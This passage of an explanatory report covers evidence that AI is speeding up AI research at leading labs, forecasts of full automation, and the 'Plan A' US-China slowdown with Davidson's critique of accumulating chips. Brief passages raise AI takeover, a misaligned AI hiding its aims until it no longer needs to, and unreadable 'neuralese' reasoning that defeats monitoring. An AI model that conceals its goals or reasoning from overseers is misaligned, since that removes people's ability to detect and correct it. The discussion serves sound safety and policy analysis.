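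The randomised trial of compute and labour would probably be the most useful for setting limits, because it would show which chips a limit has to cover. But we can't infer from a trial with two or ten times the usual labour what a million AI researchers would do with the same chips. As AI systems take over more of the work, companies could repeat the trial with larger and larger AI workforces and see whether σ changes.

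## What AI companies have measured and what researchers expect

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures in 2026 on how much AI contributes to their own research. AI agents now do much of the work at all three. Estimates of how much this has sped up overall AI progress range from no significant change to a doubling. In November, several forecasters moved their dates for full automation earlier, largely because of the higher estimate.

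### What the companies report

Anthropic tracks how much of its research and development work AI does at different levels of automation. Chan and colleagues report that the share AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Projections from these two points depend heavily on the assumed curve. If the share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would reach 100% around November 2027, while an S-shaped curve would reach 90% around the end of 2026. Anthropic's engineers also ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

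OpenAI reported in September that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that they write code faster and run more experiments than before. It warned that overall progress probably won't speed up as much, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

In a November follow-up, OpenAI separated research inputs, such as spending on agents, from outputs, such as experiments and better models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference (running finished models). Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

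Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. However, in an interview published in late November, senior DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

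Both DeepMind statements could be true. AI could be contributing a lot even if the index rises no faster than before, because ideas get harder to find. But Kavukcuoglu's remark included no figure, so it is weak evidence that the pace has changed since October.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining employee surveys and internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

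The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

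METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers.

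Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had already passed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

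A pseudonymous forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew the graph by model family in *dprkay's Shortform* and suggested that part of the rise was a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models. In the redrawn graph, progress after the jump is 1.63 times as fast as before. This matters for forecasts because a one-off jump would add to total progress without raising the pace afterwards.

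### Time horizons

METR's best-known measurement covers public models from all the leading companies. METR gives AI agents software tasks, times how long human experts take to do them, and estimates how the agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

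Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. The best public models reach 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026. The older trend, in which time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, implied somewhat under 20 hours.

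The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

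Progress is less impressive on tasks without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures of AI ability and found a similar pattern. The three measures that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train AI on automatically checked answers.

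AI research requires skill at writing and testing training programs, which is largely checkable work, and at choosing research directions, which is not. It may take months to find out whether a chosen direction was good.

### From delegated tasks to faster progress

The share of tasks AI completes, researchers' speed and the pace of AI progress are different quantities, and a large rise in one can come with only a small rise in the next.

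If AI instantly does tasks that used to fill 26% of researchers' time, and all their other work takes as long as before, they can do 1/(1−0.26), or about 1.35, times as much work. The gain is larger if AI also helps with the remaining tasks, and smaller if the 26% includes extra experiments and code that nobody would previously have thought worth the effort. Similarly, researchers who produce eight times as much code may speed up their research by much less, because writing code is only part of their job.

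Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's estimate to calculate how much faster researchers must be working. If software and training compute each supplied half of earlier progress and only software has sped up, software must improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of software progress requires nine times as much labour.

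The same calculation shows how much the answer depends on where in METR's range the truth lies.

| Speed-up of overall progress | Speed-up of software | Speed-up of research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra estimates that doubling the rate of software progress would take about a tenfold speed-up in research, because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner and the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the pace. The estimate also assumes that each researcher works faster. A company that hired more people instead would need about 39 times as many to triple the rate of software progress, using Forethought's median allowance for duplicated work.

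Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which fits Cotra's figure well. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. So the agreement is only weak support for a tenfold gain.

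Cunningham and colleagues set out what someone would have to measure to connect these quantities properly. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. With A for the efficiency of algorithms, Ȧ for the speed at which it improves and C for AI capability, the feedback loop sustains its own acceleration when

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term covers the direct effect of past discoveries on the speed of new ones, including the rising difficulty of finding them. The product covers the feedback loop through AI. In it, ε(C, A) measures how much capability rises when algorithms improve, and ε(Ȧ, C) measures how much research speeds up when capability rises. Delegation figures are weak evidence about ε(Ȧ, C) and don't measure the other terms.

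Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest gaps are in three kinds of data. Companies would need to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI. They would also need to measure AI's contribution to research directly, for example by counting the share of technical advances that AI produced, because AI could write nearly all of a company's code and still produce few of its advances.

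### Gradual ramp or threshold ahead

If AI speeds up research gradually, some of the progress that would otherwise come during the peak could happen earlier, at a manageable pace, provided a good part of the total comes before the rate gets very high. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress in the past year, so the acceleration has brought forward about one year. Forethought estimates that six to 16 years of progress would remain at full automation. The gradual speedup has therefore done little so far to spread out the progress.

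Progress can also speed up very quickly without a sudden jump. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from November, estimates that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and one version of its model assumes 1.2 times for May. The extra speed due to AI would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it kept multiplying by 3.5 every six months, progress would be nearly ten times as fast by November 2027. The year until then would contain about four years of progress, and the following six months another nine. This is only an illustration, since it rests on two uncertain figures and ignores all limits, but it shows how exponential growth puts most of the progress at the end.

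The acceleration may not yet be able to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require research productivity to rise by 15% per index point. They put the actual gain at about 9%, based on a reported fourfold speed-up. Newer reports of a twelvefold gain suggest that the gain per point has risen. At 15% per point, productivity would triple in about eight points, which would take Anthropic's models a little over three months at their current pace of 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading of METR's graph. If staff productivity took longer than that to go from a fourfold to a twelvefold gain, the gain per point was still below the threshold. This assumes that the two versions of the index use comparable points.

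Tom Davidson, whose simulation appeared in an earlier section, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's assessment strongly suggests full automation will come sooner, but only moderately raises the probability that progress will then accelerate on fixed compute. AI labour has grown faster with each gain in capability than he expected, but some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier without more research effort. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will slow progress later.

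METR's result counts against the strongest claims about such a shortage. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, software must be improving about 2.4 times as fast. Under the earlier assumptions about research spending and duplication, this requires an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour a little above 0.75. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate was close to zero and compatible with values up to about 0.7. But at the low end of METR's range, an elasticity just under 0.6 would be enough, so the conflict depends on an estimate that outsiders can't fully check.

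The evidence therefore fits a gradual acceleration that has already started and a threshold that may still lie ahead, where progress becomes self-sustaining. To tell whether progress has crossed that threshold, a company would have to check whether it keeps accelerating while chips and staff stay fixed, but all the leading companies are adding chips.

### Sceptics

Some researchers doubt that the companies' figures show anything exceptional. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that AI writing more code shows the technology is helpful, rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of joining a "hype train". Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just days before it warned about self-improvement, so it had a reason to make its technology sound powerful. Giansiracusa's objection is strong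 against figures about code but weaker against METR's later assessment, which measured how quickly the models themselves improved.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on the work that AI does inside OpenAI and Google. By his figures, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The forecasts for the same models are 33 times too high at OpenAI and 41 times too high at Google. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

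The growth rate is the more important part of this argument. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, AI's performance on real work would be about a year and a half behind its performance on benchmarks. A widening gap would mean that benchmarks overstate the pace of progress as well as the level. But four months of data from one company are not much evidence of a trend.

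Naam lists three objections from readers: the capabilities index may be a poor basis for the comparison, Anthropic may be far ahead of the others, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The last could matter a lot at an 80% success rate, because no AI could score above 80% if a fifth of the tasks at each length were impossible. At 50% the gap looks smaller, since OpenAI's agents complete almost half of two- to four-hour tasks and METR's horizon for the best public models is 27 hours. Agents that fail often can still speed up research when failures are easy to notice, but people can't leave them to run a long project alone.

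METR's lower figure for all developers together gives some support to the suggestion that Anthropic is ahead. The suggestion is hard to test because Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam calls this lack of detail irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's new open-ended tasks, said it was unsurprising that models do badly on them, according to Newsroom America. If models keep doing badly on such tasks, people will still have to choose research directions, and the pace at which people work will limit the peak rate.

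### What AI researchers said in interviews

In August and September 2025, before most of these measurements existed, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and what risks and policies the researchers saw. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

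Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected a gradual path, with AI first helping programmers, then handling parts of research, and finally running whole research cycles. They disagreed about what would follow, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Four described progress in terms of task length and expected systems to go from tasks of one or two hours to projects of 40 hours or more. METR's figure of 27 hours is about two-thirds of 40 hours, at least for checkable tasks.

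Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would release systems capable of AI research, ten expected the systems to stay internal and four expected a public release. Participants most often cited competitive advantage as the reason for secrecy. Ten participants mentioned scarce compute, which a company could use either to serve customers or to speed up its own research. If companies choose research, public models will lag behind internal ones, and outsiders will be late to notice an acceleration.

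Almost all participants favoured policies that make companies more transparent, but they split on whether regulators should set "red lines" that trigger a strong response. We can't infer from this sample how common these views are among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% took part. They found many participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through recommendations, so people who consider the subject a distraction were probably less likely to be included.

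### Forecasts after METR's assessment

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply within three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. By November, all the group's forecasters thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

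Their methods give somewhat different dates for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of staff's self-reported speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
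| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Research taste is the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The straight-line method doesn't assume that progress speeds up any further, so its early date doesn't depend on an explosion. But the methods aren't independent, because they all rely on data from Anthropic or METR. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

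Under the group's own model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues think this suggests the model was wrong, but the estimate could also be wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027. They later revised this figure to 75%. Yet by METR's estimate, the AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI speeds up research at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed, or the acceleration is smaller than METR estimates.

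Paul Christiano, who had long expected a comparatively gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano warned in November that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, and that he called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is more cautious and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

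These forecasts extrapolate furthest from the measurements when they predict AI's research judgement. A superhuman AI researcher would have to choose research directions better than the best people do, yet when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Forecasters can reply that scores on many tasks have risen quickly from near zero, and that Anthropic's internal models may be better than the public ones METR tested. Nobody has published a long enough record of AI's research judgement to show how fast it is improving, so a forecast of full automation in 2027 depends mostly on assuming that this judgement will improve about as fast as AI's coding did.

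## A detailed scenario of a US-China slowdown and the problem of accumulating chips

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed plan so far for slowing an intelligence explosion. In its year-by-year scenario, the United States and China agree to hold back AI software from about 2030, a policy the group calls Plan A, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Compute keeps growing throughout, by a factor of about 10,000 in total. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that so many chips would make an explosion far faster if the agreement broke down.

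### What Plan A proposes

Without government action, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's launch post. In the story, the two governments make their deal the year before. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, explains its four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026:

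- **Buying time.** The deal bans rapid explosions driven by automated research, so that AI improves every year at something closer to its historical pace.
- **Research transparency.** Companies publish how they train their systems and what goes on in their research data centres. Conversations with customers stay private.
- **Broad diffusion.** Companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so that no single company or government has an overwhelming advantage.
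- **Reversibility.** If the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began.

Kokotajlo says diffusion mostly follows from slower, more open research. The plan includes reversibility to fix a problem that its other parts create, which is that a pause gives the world time to accumulate chips.

Under the deal, companies may look for new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body, the Consortium, decides which are too dangerous to use. The deal also caps how capable AI may become, and both countries raise the cap at the same rate. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes the later stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the mid-2030s, the countries stop at AI systems about as able as the best human experts. Enormous numbers of these systems then work on alignment, the problem of making AI's goals reliably match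 what people intend. Once people are sure that the AI is trustworthy, perhaps around 2040, they give it the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and an intelligence explosion follows soon after.

Plan A therefore spreads out the rise only up to the level of top human experts. It then caps progress for several years before permitting an explosion on far more chips than the world had in 2030. Alexander explains that the explosion comes so soon after the handover mainly for the sake of the story, and that the AI systems should wait until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe. But if the AI systems did not slow the explosion down, its peak could be much higher than the peak the deal had prevented.

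Life would still change quickly during the slowdown. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and countries then limit growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and trading permits for it. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone receives a share of the proceeds.

This growth depends on chips. In the scenario, the world's stock of compute grows fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040. Total growth is a little over 100-fold by the start of 2033 and about 10,000-fold by 2040.

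Early in this path, compute grows faster than it has in recent years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, and that each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the time needed for the next expansion. At 2.2-fold a year, the stock would grow only elevenfold in three years. To reach 100-fold in that time, AI and robots would have to greatly speed up the construction of chip factories and data centres.

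### What a scenario can and cannot show

The authors wrote a story because they think most AI policy proposals fail what they call "scenario scrutiny". Describing in detail how a proposal would succeed often reveals that it depends on unlikely events or has side effects its supporters hadn't mentioned. A general call to slow AI down, for instance, can omit what happens to the chips. Because the story specifies how many chips there would be each year, Davidson could calculate what would happen if the deal failed.

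A scenario is weak evidence that a plan would work. The authors recommend the deal and predict only what would happen if it were made. Alexander says they let America make only good decisions but required other countries to behave believably, which includes trying to cheat when cheating would benefit them. The scenario is therefore a fairly serious test of whether China might sign, but it provides no evidence that several American presidents in a row would keep to the deal. The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if they did.

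In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, Larsen (2026) notes that nobody has publicly worked out a rival proposal in nearly as much depth. This can make comparisons misleading, because a rough proposal has fewer visible faults than a detailed one. Larsen would like to see competing scenarios for the most promising alternatives.

A deal in 2029 now looks about two years too late, based on the group's November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues. Alexander estimates that the technology for checking compliance would take one to two years to prepare, so on those forecasts the work would have to start almost immediately.

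### The arithmetic of dry tinder

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson imagines a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study it. The fire stands for a software-driven explosion, and the tinder stands mostly for chips.

The calculation starts from an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor of K, the explosion speeds up by

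5^(log₁₀ K)

A 100-fold increase speeds up the explosion by a factor of 5², or 25. A 10,000-fold increase speeds it up by a factor of 5⁴, or 625, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would originally have lasted a year would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 14 hours if it broke down in 2040.

The estimate applies the C^λ rule from the growth equation with λ at 0.7, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the speed of research by about 5. Forethought's median λ of 0.6 gives speed-ups of 16 in 2033 and 250 in 2040, and a λ of 0.5 gives 10 and 100. The 2033 figure is fairly robust to this choice, but the 2040 figure isn't, because any error in λ compounds over four tenfold increases. Nobody has evidence on how research responds to an increase that large.

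The amount of compute is also uncertain. If the stock grew only 2.2-fold a year, progress in 2033 would be about five times as fast, rather than 25. For 2040, the scenario's own range of growth rates implies a speed-up of about 240 to 1,600 times. In the interview, Kokotajlo suggested that people who resumed racing might have one or two orders of magnitude more compute than before, which would make progress five to 25 times as fast, already enough to cause the problem Davidson describes.

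More projects could also start an explosion. By 2040, a company with 1% of the world's chips would have 100 times as many as the whole world had in 2030. Under the fivefold rule, it could run an explosion 25 times as fast as one using every chip on Earth at the start of the deal. Plan A is meant to let dozens of companies catch up, so if the deal broke down, there might be many such projects.

The Consortium's list of banned algorithms adds to the danger. These algorithms are all public, so a country that decided to cheat could put years of unused improvements into its systems at once. These gains would come on top of the speed-up from chips.

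### Steps that chips cannot shorten

A 14-hour explosion is hard to believe, since extra chips shorten training runs and experiments only partly. Suppose an explosion would take 365 days with the chips of 2030, and F of those days go to steps that no amount of compute can speed up. If compute makes everything else s times as fast, the explosion takes

F + (365 − F)/s days.

| Share of the original year that compute cannot shorten | Length in 2033 (s = 25) | Length in 2040 (s = 625) |
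|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
| 5% | 32 days | 19 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 37 days |
| 25% | 102 days | 92 days |

An explosion in 2040 could finish within a day only if fixed steps took up no more than ten hours of the original year. If they took up even 5% of the year, the speed-up would be about 19 times rather than 600. The 2033 speed-up would fall proportionally less, from 25 times to 11.

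Fixed steps also change when the danger builds up. With a fixed share of 10%, the first 100-fold increase in chips shortens the explosion from a year to 50 days, and the next 100-fold increase shortens it by only another 13 days. Most of the harm from accumulating chips would then come in the first three years of the deal, when compute also grows fastest.

The share may not stay fixed, however, because a company in a race could skip tests and shorten its training runs. More compute could also let each generation of AI make a bigger jump, so fewer generations would be needed. The table is therefore better evidence against an explosion lasting hours than against one lasting weeks. Even a few weeks would give governments very little time to respond.

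### Mutually assured compute destruction

The plan's safeguard is to make the extra chips easy to destroy, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. The chips also stop working unless they regularly receive an encrypted message from the rival country. If China detects that the United States has broken the deal, it stops sending the messages and destroys the data centres in Mongolia. The United States can do the same to those in Canada if China breaks it. Kokotajlo says the data centres are in third countries so that an attack on them need not kill anyone or start a world war.

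Each country may keep in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, about as much compute as it had before the deal. If the safeguard works, the world returns to roughly its original stock of chips, but not to its original software, because nobody can destroy a published algorithm.

The slowdown depends on noticing violations in time. In Alexander's description, the US and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records and the electricity use of large data centres, and move nearly all of them to sites that both countries can inspect. The AI Futures Project thinks 98.5% of existing chips could be found. The initial monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

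The remaining 1.5% seems manageable for some time. By the fivefold rule, a project with 1.5% of the chips would move about 19 times slower than one with all of them, so an explosion that would otherwise take a year would take 19. This roughly matches the scenario's estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade. In the launch discussion, some readers worried that a secret project might instead discover a much more efficient kind of AI. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replied that such sudden improvements have been rare at low levels of compute. That record is reassuring about people working at their usual pace, but less so about a secret project that already has some AI researchers.

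Davidson is more worried about cheating at the inspected sites. A country could secretly tamper with the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of expert AI systems to search for weaknesses, and begin an intelligence explosion before anyone noticed. If detection took several days, the explosion might be over by then. The country might also copy its AI models and research results elsewhere before it lost the data centres. Davidson suggests making AI systems everywhere refuse to look for such weaknesses, but people trying to strengthen the monitoring would need to look for them too.

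Plan A includes some protection against copying. Data centres' outside connections would be so slow that sending out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. These measures could stop the theft of a large model if the monitoring still worked. A new algorithm is much harder to contain, because a researcher can remember the idea.

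A fixed three-day delay in detection would defeat the safeguard if the explosion took 14 hours. If it took 37 days, the delay would use up 8% of that time, and progress would probably be slower in those early days than later. If Davidson's figure for 2040 is too high, inspectors have a much better chance of detecting the explosion in time than he suggests.

Once a country had detected cheating, it would still have to destroy the cheater's data centres quickly. The cheating country might have disabled the shutdown mechanism on its chips and sent soldiers to defend the buildings. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres. A third power would make stopping a cheater harder. If Europe caught up, it might place some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then need China's help to stop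 a European intelligence explosion, but China might be cheating with Europe.

### Whether a country would carry out the threat

Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a country would use the safeguard even if it could. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. In Plan A, the same fear would stop a country from punishing the other for cheating. If the United States broke the deal, China would expect to lose its own data centres if it destroyed the American ones, whereas both countries would keep theirs if China chose to race instead.

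Losing the data centres might not help China catch up. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. But the United States has 80% of the chips in cold storage and China has 8%, the same split as before the deal. Carrying out the threat would therefore reduce China's compute from about 57% of America's to 10%. The United States might also have already copied its newest software to safety.

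The destruction would also extend far beyond computing. A country that lost only its data centres could quickly rebuild them with AI-run factories and robots, so the plan lets the rival destroy those too. By the 2030s they make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for AI, successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its products. The pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater, and a government that took a few days to decide might lose by waiting.

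The main reply concerns the danger AI poses to its owner. In highlights of the interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode by accident or turn a president into a dictator, whereas under current conditions advanced AI would more likely than not turn on the people who built it. He also expects the deal to resemble the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union more than a treaty. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, even while the two governments kept spying on each other.

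This argument explains well why a country would refrain from cheating. A leader who believed that a two-week explosion would probably end in disaster would have little reason to start one, even without a threat of punishment. The argument gives less reason to think that the victim of cheating would destroy its own prosperity in response. China would do so only if it thought that the American project was very dangerous to everyone and that destroying the data centres would stop it.

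The fear that supports the deal could also fade. If a decade of alignment research seemed to go well, leaders would become less afraid of their own AI just as the stock of chips peaked. Their confidence might be justified, and then an explosion would also be less dangerous. But Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needs to, so apparent success could weaken the deal without making the AI safe.

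Davidson considers whether, as the chips accumulated, highly reliable AI systems could be given the power to bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would remove the delay and make the threat believable. But a false alarm would destroy much of the world economy, and even a 1% chance of one each year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade.

### Freezing chips and advancing through software

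Davidson proposes the opposite plan, in which governments would ban new chip factories and additional compute, and AI would improve slowly through better software. If this agreement broke down, an explosion would run on about as many chips as it would have without one, and the slow progress in the meantime would have used up some of the available software improvements. The danger would be roughly the same as if there had been no agreement, and the explosion would not be 25 or 600 times faster.

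Some people close to Plan A support the idea. In the launch discussion, one commenter proposed a very similar plan, called "Plan A*", and guessed that tight limits on compute could in many cases provide 15 to 30 extra years by themselves. Someone replied that it was one of about five plans that can compete with the one in the scenario. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he doesn't think the AI Futures Project is sure either.

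Alignment is the best reason to prefer more chips. With plenty of compute, companies can run very large models that reason in ordinary language, so people and other AI systems can check their reasoning for signs of deception. Getting the same ability from fewer chips might require smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. Davidson calls this "a big deal". He adds that developers will eventually have to make neuralese safe anyway, unless they ban it forever. Under Plan A they could have very capable, readable AI to help with that work, while a freeze would leave them starting with weaker AI. A large stock of chips can also run far more AI workers for alignment research.

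Secret projects are harder to keep small under a freeze. An algorithm is much easier to steal than a data centre, so the official projects' progress would leak to the hidden ones. The hidden projects' share of compute would not shrink either. If legitimate compute grew 100-fold, a hidden share of 1.5% would fall to 0.015%, but in a freeze it would stay at 1.5%. Davidson suggests better security, algorithms that work well only at large scale, and software tailored so closely to the official chips that it runs badly on others. Gundlach and colleagues present evidence that the largest past algorithmic improvements helped most at large scale, which gives some reason to think that relying on scale-dependent algorithms could work. This approach would fail if someone discovered a method that needed little compute.

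Davidson argues for starting with software because that policy is easier to reverse. If governments froze chips and then found that they could not make neuralese safe, they could allow more chips, though building them would take time. If they instead built chips first and then found that they could not detect cheating quickly enough, they would have to destroy enormously valuable property to change course. Reversibility matters because people would learn a lot in the first few years about verification, secret projects and alignment.

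One difficulty with this argument is that governments can destroy chips, however reluctantly, but cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. Years of software progress would leave every country permanently closer to dangerous AI, even if all of them later agreed to stop. Plan A has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since its companies keep publishing new algorithms that they may not use. Davidson's argument is strongest if a freeze also keeps software research slow and its results secret, but secrecy would remove much of the transparency that lets countries check on each other.

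The balance of power with China makes an agreement harder to design. Before the deal, the United States has ten times as much compute as China and better algorithms. Plan A narrows the compute gap to less than two to one and closes the algorithm gap through publication. Davidson fears that if the deal then collapsed, China might win the race and a single dictator might end up ruling the world. Even if the countries destroyed the new data centres, China would lose the chips it had gained but keep the algorithms, and probably the latest chip technology. He considers this a serious but not decisive objection, because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover more than it increases the risk of Chinese domination.

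A freeze would preserve the American lead in chips, which Davidson would like, but this could make it unacceptable to China. Alexander argues that China would sign partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie, but a freeze that kept a ten-to-one American lead in chips would not be a tie. The United States might have to give China some of its chips or share the benefits of AI in another way, and either would reduce the advantage that the freeze was supposed to protect.

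### Default risk and the chance of failure

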